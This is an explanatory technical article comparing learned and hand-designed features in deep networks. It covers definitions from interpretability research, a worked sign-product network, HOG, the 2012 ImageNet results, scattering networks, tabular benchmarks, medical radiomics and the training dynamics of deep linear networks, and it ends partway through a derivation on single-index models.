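# Learned and hand-designed features in deep networks, and how far mathematics can describe them

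## What is a feature, and what does it mean to learn one?

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a model computes from its raw input and uses in later steps. A spam filter might use the number of exclamation marks in a message, and a program that reads handwriting might use the number of closed loops in a character. For a long time, engineers chose most features by hand, which is called feature engineering, and training only determined how much each one counted. In deep learning, the model learns many of them during training instead. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the typical result for images. The first layer of the network takes an array of pixel values and detects edges at particular places and angles, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then whole objects. A general-purpose procedure learns these features from data,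 without engineers designing them.

The people who build a network do not choose its intermediate computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain trained networks from their internal workings, that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. What the model has learned is stored in a long list of numbers, and mathematics can so far describe only some of what those numbers do.

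### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where n is its depth. The last function is the output layer. The ones before it are hidden layers, where "hidden" means only that their results are intermediate.

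Each unit in a typical hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, and the list of all the activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. Without the nonlinearity, adding layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have parts that move information between positions in a text, but they contain blocks of this kind too, with a nonlinearity (ReLU in the original design) between two sets of weights.

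Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The mean squared difference between output and correct label is a common one. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights and biases, written together as θ, by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size called the learning rate. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats, often millions of times. Practical versions estimate the slopes from small random batches of data and refine the step, but the principle is the same.

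### Models with fixed features

The natural comparison is a model in which the features never change. A linear model has the form

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

In a linear model, a person chooses the features φ₁ to φₘ, and training sets only the weights. The model is linear in the weights, but the features can be arbitrarily complicated. Theorists like these models because their training is easy to analyze. With squared error, the loss is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Gradient descent with a small enough step therefore reaches the best fit, and ordinary algebra gives a formula for the weights it converges to.

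A kernel method uses the same model without listing the features. It relies on a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs that equals the sum of the products of their features: K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + … The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Training only has to find one coefficient per example, so the list of features can be infinitely long. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2), corresponds to a list that contains every product of powers of the input variables, with the higher powers scaled down. The features are still fixed before training starts.

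### The product of two signs

A small task shows the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and the label is their product, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Apart from how the values are coded, this is XOR ("exclusive or"), the standard textbook example of a function that a linear model on the raw inputs cannot represent.

Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. When we add its outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the weighted terms cancel, leaving 2b. The same happens for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the labels sum to 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so f cannot match all four. It cannot even match their signs, since 2b would have to be both positive and negative. The best fit by squared error has w₁ = w₂ = b = 0, so the model outputs zero for every input, with a mean squared error of 1.

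An engineer who knows the task can add the feature φ = x₁x₂ and fit f = wφ, which makes the problem easy to solve. The loss becomes (w − 1)², and gradient descent from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to w = 1 at each step.

A suitable kernel, such as K(x, x′) = (x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)², can also solve the task. Expanding the square shows that this kernel corresponds to the features x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. For the task's four inputs, the kernel equals 4 when two inputs have the same label and 0 when they do not, and coefficients of ±1/8 on the four examples reproduce every label. Whoever chose to square the bracket supplied the feature x₁x₂ without writing it down explicitly. Without the square, the method fails just as the linear model did.

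A network with one hidden layer of four units needs neither the product nor a well-chosen kernel:

f = ½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

Call the four activations h₁ to h₄, in the order of the formula.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
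| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Each of the four hidden units is active for exactly one input, and the output is a weighted sum of the four. The task is therefore linear in the hidden representation, even though the network never multiplies x₁ by x₂.

Two units are enough, rather than four, for the version with inputs 0 and 1. *L2 deep feedforward networks*, a set of university lecture slides by Kang, solves it with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and output h₁ − 2h₂. The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, which makes the answer a linear function of the hidden units. All of these worked solutions prove that a small network can represent the function, but they don't show whether gradient descent finds such weights from a random start.

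### What the word refers to

In this example, "feature" could mean at least four things. It could mean x₁, an input variable, which is the usual sense in statistics. It could mean h₁, the response of a single unit; the textbook draft *Feedforward Deep Networks* notes that people sometimes use the word this way. It could mean the combination ½(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which gives the product, though no single unit does. This combination is a direction in the four-dimensional space of activations, and much of the research on language models now looks for features of this form. Or it could mean the idea "the signs agree", a human concept that the direction happens to match.

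*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) attributes much of the confusion about features to the word's two meanings. Papers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, sometimes use "feature" for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long distinguished the two as the vehicle of a representation and its content. The distinction is useful because researchers can ask which properties of the world a model represents without asking which neurons or directions represent them.

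Even among people who use "feature" to mean the vehicle, usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits (subnetworks that produce a behaviour) as possible meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. Under this definition, researchers still have to find out how a feature relates to any human concept.

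Attempts to define a feature have not gone well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts protein folding may rely on chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Or it could be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper uses this last definition, but concedes that it is slightly circular and that committing to any definition early would be a mistake.

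The product network shows how serious the problem with "any function" is. Its four possible inputs produce four perpendicular hidden representations, so every function of the inputs is a direction in the hidden layer. For instance, x₁ is ½(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄). If a feature only had to be readable from the activations, the layer would contain every possible feature.

Barez and colleagues add a requirement that deals with this. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that pushing the activations along it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Raising h₁ and h₃ and lowering h₂ and h₄ by the same amount pushes the hidden layer along the direction for x₁ but leaves the output unchanged, whereas pushing it along the direction for the product changes the output. By this test the product is a feature of the network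 and x₁ is not, which seems right. The definition still depends on the word "concept", which the survey doesn't use quite consistently. Its formal entry allows concepts that have no natural human description, but its discussion of features ties them to concepts that people can interpret.

When a network appears to learn a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two small language models and followed about fifty long-lived features in each. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, these features already responded to much the same inputs as at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. The features therefore formed in the first one per cent of training if they are defined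 by what they respond to, but much later if they are defined by their directions. This contrast is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers matched features across time by the similarity of their responses, which favours features whose responses stay the same.

### Learning as change

Theorists of deep learning mostly ask whether a network's internal quantities change and leave aside the question of what a feature is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by fourteen researchers, calls the definition of feature learning "much debated" but reports agreement that, at minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must move away from their initial values during training.

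A network can solve a task without learning features. If we fix the hidden weights of the product network at the values above, set the output weights to zero and train only the output weights, gradient descent brings them to ½, ½, −½ and −½. This solves the task without changing any hidden activation, because the model being trained is a linear model on four fixed features. Something close to this can happen even when all the weights are trained, in what theorists call the lazy regime.

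A change in the representation is not enough to count as feature learning either. If we double every hidden weight in the product network and halve every output weight, all the activations double but the function stays the same, and we would not call that learning. The useful definition is therefore change that adapts the representation to the data and the task, but "adapts" is hard to express as a formula.

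Deep learning theory uses a more precise criterion for feature learning, which Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. It is based on how the network's output responds to small changes in the weights. The neural tangent kernel takes two inputs, x and x′, multiplies the output's slope with respect to each weight at x by the same slope at x′, and adds up the products. Feature learning occurs when this kernel changes during training. Kunin and colleagues contrast this criterion with the vocabulary of interpretability, which has produced many insights but generally lacks precise mathematical form. However, a change in the kernel does not by itself show what the network has learned to detect. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among ten open problems that they expect theory to solve within a decade.

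### Why full access is not enough

Neural networks are often called black boxes. Outsiders often can't inspect a commercial model, but the company that trained it can, and it still has difficulty understanding how the model works. Simon and colleagues point out that a deep learning system consists of an architecture, a dataset, a loss and a learning rule, all of them explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Few sciences have this much access to what they study. Biologists, for example, have to infer the equations that govern a cell, while the equations that govern a network were written by people. Simon and colleagues think networks are hard to understand because they are complex. Their many parts interact in nonlinear ways, and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

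The product network has twelve weights, from which we can work out everything about it. Because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, its formula simplifies to ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|). The input plane divides into four wedges, and the network is linear in each. Where x₁ is larger than |x₂|, for example, f is x₂. Every ReLU network divides its inputs this way, into regions where a fixed set of units is active and the output is linear. But a single layer of 100 units with 100 inputs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ such regions, about 10³⁰, each with its own formula. Modern models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so a complete description of one exists but is far too long to be useful.

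A short description, however, has to leave something out, even in this example. "The network multiplies its inputs" is true for the four inputs in the task, but given 2 and 3, the network returns 2 instead of 6. Another network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1, is also right on all four but returns 4 for 2 and 3. We can detect these errors because we have a formula for the product to compare the networks with. We have no such formula for telling dogs from cats by their pixels, and Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because such a formula is hard to write down.

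## Do learned features beat designed ones?

Engineers spent decades designing features that partly solve tasks without a known formula, such as telling dogs from cats. Whether a network does better by learning its own features depends on the data. On photographs, learned features outperformed designed ones by a wide margin in 2012 and have stayed ahead. On tables that mix numbers and categories, decision trees with columns added by hand remained competitive until very recently. On medical scans, neither kind is reliably better, because both often lose accuracy when a model is used at a new hospital.

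### How a designed image feature works

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) uses four steps to describe a piece of an image by the directions of its edges. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs popularised it in 2005 as a way to find pedestrians in photographs.

1. At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same vertically. The two differences give the direction in which brightness rises fastest, and how steeply. If they are 40 and 30, the strength is √(40² + 30²) = 50 and the angle is about 37°.
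2. The program divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and makes a histogram for each, with nine bins of 20° that cover 0° to 180°. Each pixel adds its strength to the bin for its angle, so the pixel above adds 50 to the bin for 20° to 40°. Opposite directions share a bin, since a dark coat against a light wall has the same outline as a light coat against a dark one.
3. Four neighbouring cells form a block. The program joins their histograms into a list of 36 numbers and divides the list by its overall length. Doubling the contrast of the photograph doubles both the numbers and the length, so the result stays the same.
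4. The blocks overlap, and the program strings all their lists together. A window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, with a new block every 8 pixels, has 7 × 15 blocks and therefore 3,780 numbers.

Training then only sets the weights of a linear classifier, one per number. Dalal and Triggs designed the rest by hand, assuming that edges matter, lighting does not, and a shift of a few pixels should make little difference. On the harder of their two sets of photographs, the detector missed about one pedestrian in ten at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), another widely used descriptor, builds similar histograms around distinctive points in the image and rotates each one to a standard orientation.

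### The 2012 ImageNet result

Descriptors like these were the standard approach at the time of the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes after training on 1.2 million images. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the program's five guesses. According to ImageNet's official results, the best entry with designed features, from a team at the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. It combined SIFT, a colour version of SIFT, and two other descriptors for texture and overall layout. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, that worked on raw pixels. Its error was 16.4% with the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra ImageNet photographs. The fair comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, a gap large enough to change the field.

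However, the contest compared whole systems, which differed in more than their features. AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The Oxford entry, typical of the older approach, summarised each photograph's descriptors in a Fisher vector, a list of about 135,000 numbers. It then applied a linear classifier to this vector, and the classifier was the only part of the system that learned from the labels.

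A later comparison suggests that this mattered a lot. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) lists errors for several representations under the same kind of classifier, one with two hidden layers. Fisher vectors have an error of 21.6% and AlexNet 20.9%. (The contest entries did better because they averaged several networks.) Most of the 2012 gap therefore disappears when designed descriptors feed into learned hidden layers. But those hidden layers learn features too, so this is only weak evidence for designed features. Networks also had far more room to improve. The same paper gives an error of 5.9% for ResNet-152, a later network with 152 layers.

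### Filters from mathematics

HOG and SIFT came from trial and error as well as insight. Wavelet scattering networks are a more principled attempt at designing features. They have the structure of a deep network but use untrained filters, so comparing them with trained networks helps show what learning adds.

A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular size and direction, whose values average to zero. When a program slides one across an image, the response is large where the image contains stripes or edges of that size and direction. A small shift of the image makes the response swing between positive and negative, so the program takes its absolute value and averages it over a neighbourhood:

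S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

Here x is the image, ψ₁ a wavelet, φ a smooth averaging window, and ⋆ the sliding operation, called convolution. A small shift now changes S₁ very little. The averaging also erases where in the neighbourhood the edges were, so the program recovers some of the lost detail by applying a second, coarser wavelet before it averages:

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

With three sizes and eight directions, this gives 1 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 8² = 217 numbers per location for a grey image. The last term is three pairs of sizes times 64 pairs of directions.

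Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that the first layer of a scattering network yields descriptors much like SIFT and that the next layers add information SIFT lacks. Mallat proved that the representation changes only slightly when an image shifts or bends a little. If small shifts and bends explain most of the differences between images of the same class, a linear classifier should do well. This is roughly true of handwritten digits and textures, and Bruna and Mallat matched or beat the best results of the time on both.

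Ordinary photographs vary in many other ways. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) measured how much learning a scattering network needs to match an ordinary one. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, with a linear classifier at the end.

| Network | Learned before the classifier | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error (five guesses) |
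|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Nothing | 27.7% | 54.1% |
| Scattering with learned projections | How to combine wavelet responses | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| The same, with a learned thresholding step | How to combine them and which weak responses to suppress | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet (20 layers for CIFAR-10, 18 for ImageNet) | All filters | 8.8% | 10.9% |

The first three rows use the same wavelets. The learned parts act only on the list of responses at a single location, without comparing neighbouring pixels, yet they cut the ImageNet error from 54.1% to 10.7%. A network can therefore classify images at this level without learning to detect edges, but it must learn which combinations of edges, sizes and colours distinguish one class from another, and no known theory specifies those combinations.

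Learning less also makes a network easier to analyze, but less accurate. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues added one learned component, a dictionary of patterns, to a scattering transform. A procedure then rewrites the scattering numbers as a sum of a few of these patterns. The addition lowered the ImageNet error from 34.7% to 19.0%. When they let training adjust a second matrix in the procedure, the error fell to 16.3%, but the network no longer computed the sparse sum that their mathematics described.

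Designed filters help most when labelled data are scarce. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko replaced the early layers of a ResNet with scattering and trained only ten layers above it. This hybrid had an ImageNet error of 11.4%, against 11.1% for a fully learned ResNet with 18 layers and slightly fewer parameters. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), Oyallon and colleagues trained similar hybrids on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which also has few labels. These hybrids were substantially more accurate than comparable fully learned networks.

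Designed filters can also be trained. Gauthier and colleagues let training adjust the wavelets in *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), and the adjusted filters were the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at every training-set size they tried. Doubling the number of filters per size from 8 to 16 helped only the adjustable version. The designed wavelets give training a good starting point, and *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each filter has only a few numbers to tune. This tight constraint probably explains why tuning works even with little data.

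### Tables of mixed variables

Neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way across all photographs, but tables have no such general geometry to exploit, since neighbouring columns might be age, postcode and blood pressure. For two decades the usual choice for tables was gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether income is above 30,000, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees use only the order of the values in a column, so extreme values have little effect on them. But a tree needs many separate tests to approximate a rule about the ratio of debt to income, so engineers add the ratio as its own column.

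Two kinds of network now compete with trees. The first trains on the table at hand, as networks usually do. The second, a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, has already trained on a huge number of other tables, in TabPFN's case millions of synthetic ones. It reads the user's table as input, labels included, and predicts the missing labels without any change to its weights. (Recursive feature machines, kernel methods that learn which inputs matter, are a further competitor that a later section explains.)

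Benchmark results changed quickly in 2025 and 2026. When Erickson and colleagues launched *TabArena* (2025), a public leaderboard, boosted trees were still strong. Networks trained on each table had caught up when given more computing time and combined into ensembles, and foundation models did best on the smaller datasets. The benchmark has 51 datasets from ten fields, with 748 to 150,000 rows, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons.

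*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,030 datasets and ran eight models at their default settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for the second version of TabPFN, a boosted-tree model was best on 31.6%, a conventional network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. These similar shares understate TabPFN's performance, because the other two families each had several models and only the best score in each family counted. TabPFN had the best average rank.

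The best model depended on the kind of table. TabPFN did best on tables averaging 2,773 rows, conventional networks on larger tables (averaging 8,260 rows) with more categorical columns, and trees on tables whose columns had more lopsided distributions. Even the networks depended partly on designed features. Jiang and colleagues clipped extreme values and spread the rest evenly before training, and they warn that a plain network can perform drastically worse without such preparation.

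Foundation models have since moved well ahead on TabArena. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a version using extra computation at prediction time beat every other kind of model, including tuned ensembles, by more than 200 Elo points. A November leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026) rates TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859 and Kumo-Tabular, another foundation model, at 1,957. TabPFN-2.6, a few versions older, is rated 1,577, so TabPFN-3.5 would beat it in about 84% of comparisons. The developers' own paper, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives TabPFN-3.5 a similar rating of 1,866.

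*TabPrep* (2026) argues that model leaderboards can still understate the value of feature engineering, because recent benchmarks run trees and networks on the original columns, while serious competitors would add new ones. In June 2026, it added automatic feature engineering to the TabArena procedure and reached higher peak results than any previous method. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied a wide range of techniques to several generations of two model families. The older generations gained, but the gains became negligible for the strongest models. Data from related tables still helped. The two papers' findings are compatible if the newest models already compute most of what an engineer would add.

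### Medical scans

Hospitals have far less labelled data than ImageNet contains, and they still commonly use designed features. Radiomics extracts many measurements from an outlined region of a scan, such as a tumour. *CT radiomics with transfer learning features*, a study of crystal deposits around joints, computed 1,834 measurements, including shape, brightness statistics, texture, and the same quantities after the image was filtered, for example with wavelets. Statistical screening cut the list to 1,342, and removing near-duplicates left 758. With so many candidates and few patients, some measurements will match the diagnosis by chance, so results from a second hospital are much stronger evidence than results from the first.

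*Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* compares the two kinds of features directly. It tests models that predict from a scan whether a throat tumour carries the virus, using an outside dataset called H&N1. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive patient higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Hand-crafted features reached 0.549. Deep features from I3D, a network originally built to recognise actions in video, reached 0.700, but combining I3D with a second video network gave only 0.581. The best model found 91% of the positive patients but classified only 47% of all patients correctly, because it raised so many false alarms. Deep features ranked patients better here, but no model was accurate enough to use.

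Researchers often combine learned and hand-designed features. In *A combined model integrating deep learning, radiomics, and clinical ultrasound features*, a model with both kinds of feature predicted a thyroid cancer mutation with an AUC of 0.847 in validation, better than either kind alone. On an external group of patients, the AUC fell to 0.773, and the share of mutations the model detected fell from 89% to 66%. The 95% confidence interval for the external AUC is 0.667 to 0.878, which is too wide to show whether the model is mediocre or good.

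Sometimes neither kind of image feature helps. *Prediction of germline BRCA mutation using clinicopathologic, MRI semantic, and radiomics features* reports models trained on breast cancer patients at one centre and tested on patients at another. Radiomics alone had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62. Clinical variables alone reached 0.73, and adding a radiologist's assessments raised this to 0.77. Adding radiomics to that best model reduced its AUC to 0.59 or lower, although a simpler model improved slightly.

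Reviews such as *Radiomics* tend to recommend hand-crafted features for small single-centre studies and deep features for large multi-centre ones. The advice is sensible, but a single-centre study can't show that its features work anywhere else. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes* notes that hand-crafted results depend heavily on how someone outlines and prepares the image, while deep features are sensitive to changes in the kind of data.

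### What people still design

People make many of the choices that determine which features can form in a deep network, even though engineers often call such networks "end-to-end", meaning that training sets every step from raw input to output.

The architecture is the most obvious designed part of a learned network. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, so a 3 × 3 filter needs only nine weights. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image to every pixel of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion. This saving relies on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, as do HOG and scattering.

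Before a language model reads text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. One common method builds this vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair, so the model receives a common word as one unit instead of a row of letters. The vocabulary comes from data, but people choose the method and the vocabulary's size before the model trains.

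Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. Mirroring helps with photographs of animals, since a mirrored cat is still a cat, but it would harm a program that reads handwriting, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d" and keeps the label "b". Whoever selects the alterations is choosing which differences the network should learn to ignore, much as Dalal and Triggs did when they normalised contrast.

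The data and the objective matter at least as much. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network can't do well on it without features that separate breeds. If the same photographs were labelled only "animal" or "object", the network wouldn't need those features. For tabular foundation models, much of the design is now in the program that generates synthetic tables, and *Shaping the Prior* (2026) is about how the choice of program determines a model's quality.

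### When to use which

Plentiful data favour learned features, but data used in pretraining count too, so the size of the user's own dataset is a poor guide to which kind will work better. TabPFN, for example, does best on small tables because it has already trained on millions of others. Designed features have their clearest advantage when data are scarce and no suitable pretrained model exists. A later section covers the theory of how many examples a network needs to learn a feature that an engineer would have supplied.

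A known symmetry is worth building in. A fixed transform may be enough when shifts and small distortions account for most of the variation, as with digits and textures. When they account for only part of it, as with photographs, the scattering experiments support using a fixed transform for that part and learning the rest.

When errors can do serious harm, the medical results give little reason to trust a model just because its features were learned or because they were designed by hand. How well the model performs on patients from other hospitals is better evidence, and a simple model using clinical variables should be among the candidates.

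Designed features have a clearer advantage when a model must be audited. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), which concerns the detection of rooftop solar panels in aerial images, argues for scattering on the grounds that its filters are fixed, so we can know exactly what information they extract. With a linear classifier on top, an auditor can also see how much each measurement counts. This helps less with hundreds of correlated texture statistics, because knowing the formula for each one does not explain why it should predict a mutation. Whether high-stakes decisions should be restricted to models that people can read is a separate question, which depends on how well anyone can come to understand models with learned features.

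## How does training form a feature in a hidden layer?

Features form during training even though nothing in gradient descent refers to them. Nobody can fully trace how this happens in an ordinary network, but people can solve the equations for two simplified settings. The first is a network without the nonlinearity. The second keeps the nonlinearity but uses artificial data whose labels depend on only one or a few directions in the input space. In both settings, a hidden layer learns a direction because that direction correlates with the labels, and the strength of the correlation largely determines when the layer learns it.

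### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no ReLU or other nonlinearity between them. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns. Hidden layers make the training problem non-convex even when the network is linear, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in its review of the subject. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of training for such networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

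Their solution starts from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Suppose each input is one of four species (robin, salmon, oak or rose) and the outputs are properties such as "moves" and "has roots". A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the table of correlations into modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has a strength s. One mode contrasts animals with plants. Another contrasts robins with salmon, and is weaker because fewer properties separate the two animals.

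Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights line up with the modes. Each mode then develops independently. Let p be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and q the weight from there to its output pattern. The network reproduces the mode with strength a = pq, and the mode adds ½(s − pq)² to the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

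dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq)

Each weight's rate is proportional to the other weight, so neither can grow quickly while both are small. The product rule gives da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and p² + q² = 2a. Therefore

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

with the solution

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the value of a at the start. This is an S-shaped curve. At first a grows exponentially, at a rate of about 2s, but from such a small value that the loss barely changes. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, that is t = 1.33 for a mode of strength 3 and t = 3.45 for one of strength 1.

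A one-layer model has a single weight a per mode, so da/dt = s − a, where s is the mode's strength. If a starts at zero, then a = s(1 − e^(−t)), and every mode reaches half its final value at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength.

| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
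| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The percentages are shares of each mode's final strength. The hidden layer's response to the input pattern is p = √a. For the stronger mode, this response grows from 0.03 to 1.73. A direction in the hidden layer that hardly responded to the contrast between animals and plants now responds to it strongly, so the layer has formed a feature.

### Strong patterns first

At t = 2 the two-layer network has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one. A matrix made of few modes has low rank, so theorists say these networks have a greedy low-rank bias. If the hidden layer has k units and there are more than k modes, the network ends up with only the k strongest. Saxe and colleagues point out that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the loss can still fall in some direction. Training can slow down near a saddle for a long time,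 but there are no bad local minima where it could get stuck.

Smaller starting weights increase the bias. With a₀ = 0.000001, the half-way times become 2.49 and 6.91, so the gap between the modes doubles. Extra layers increase it as well. For L layers of weights that start equal, the equation becomes

da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)·(s − a)

which gives the earlier equations for L = 1 and L = 2. With L = 3 and a₀ = 0.001, the half-way times are 3.14 and 9.14. Simon and colleagues list two more factors that strengthen the bias, noise from small training batches and a penalty on large weights. They also mention a hypothesis about why the bias might help: strong modes are more likely to be signal and weak ones noise. If so, a network that stops training early keeps mostly signal, though it also misses patterns that are real but weak.

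The exact solution needs special initial weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximates training from small random weights. They then trained a nonlinear network, which used the S-shaped function tanh in its hidden layer, on the same task of 32 items and 1,000 properties generated from a five-level family tree. Its modes appeared in the same order and along similar curves. However, tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so the theory should fit best early in training. Saxe and colleagues also warn that the match probably depends on the task.

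Some support comes from psychology, where researchers had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts. The 2023 review *Neural networks* reports that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of this behaviour, including how broad categories gradually separate into narrower ones.

### The first step in a nonlinear network

A linear network cannot learn a feature such as the product of two signs. To study how nonlinear features form, theorists often use a single-index model, in which the label depends on the input through one direction:

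y = g(u·x)

The input x consists of d independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, u is an unknown unit vector, and g is a function of one variable. A hidden unit has learned the relevant feature when its weight vector w points along u.

Take a network f(x) = Σ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x) with nonlinearity σ, and suppose its output is close to zero at the start. For half the mean squared error, the first gradient step changes a unit's weight vector by

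Δw = ηv·E[y σ′(w·x) x]

where η is the learning rate, E is the average over the data, and σ′ is the slope of σ. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Each unit therefore adds up the inputs that activate it, weighted by their labels.

For Gaussian inputs, the average of x times a function equals the average slope of that function, a result known as Stein's lemma. Applying it gives

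Δw = ηv·( E[g′(u·x)σ′(w·x)]·u + E[g(u·x)σ″(w·x)]·w )

The gradient step therefore changes w only in the plane spanned by u and w. The first term moves w towards u or −u, depending on signs, and the second lengthens or shortens it. In high dimensions a random w is almost perpendicular to u, so u·x and w·x are nearly independent, and the coefficient of u is roughly E[g′(z)]·E[σ′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z. For ReLU units, E[σ′(z)] is ½. The first step therefore has a component along u whenever the average slope of g is not zero, which is equivalent to the label having a linear correlation with u·x.

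The average slope of g is ½ if g is itself a ReLU, and 3 if g(z) = z³. For g(z) = z² it is 0, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. It is also 0 for g(z) = z³ − 3z, because z³ and 3z both have an average slope of 3.

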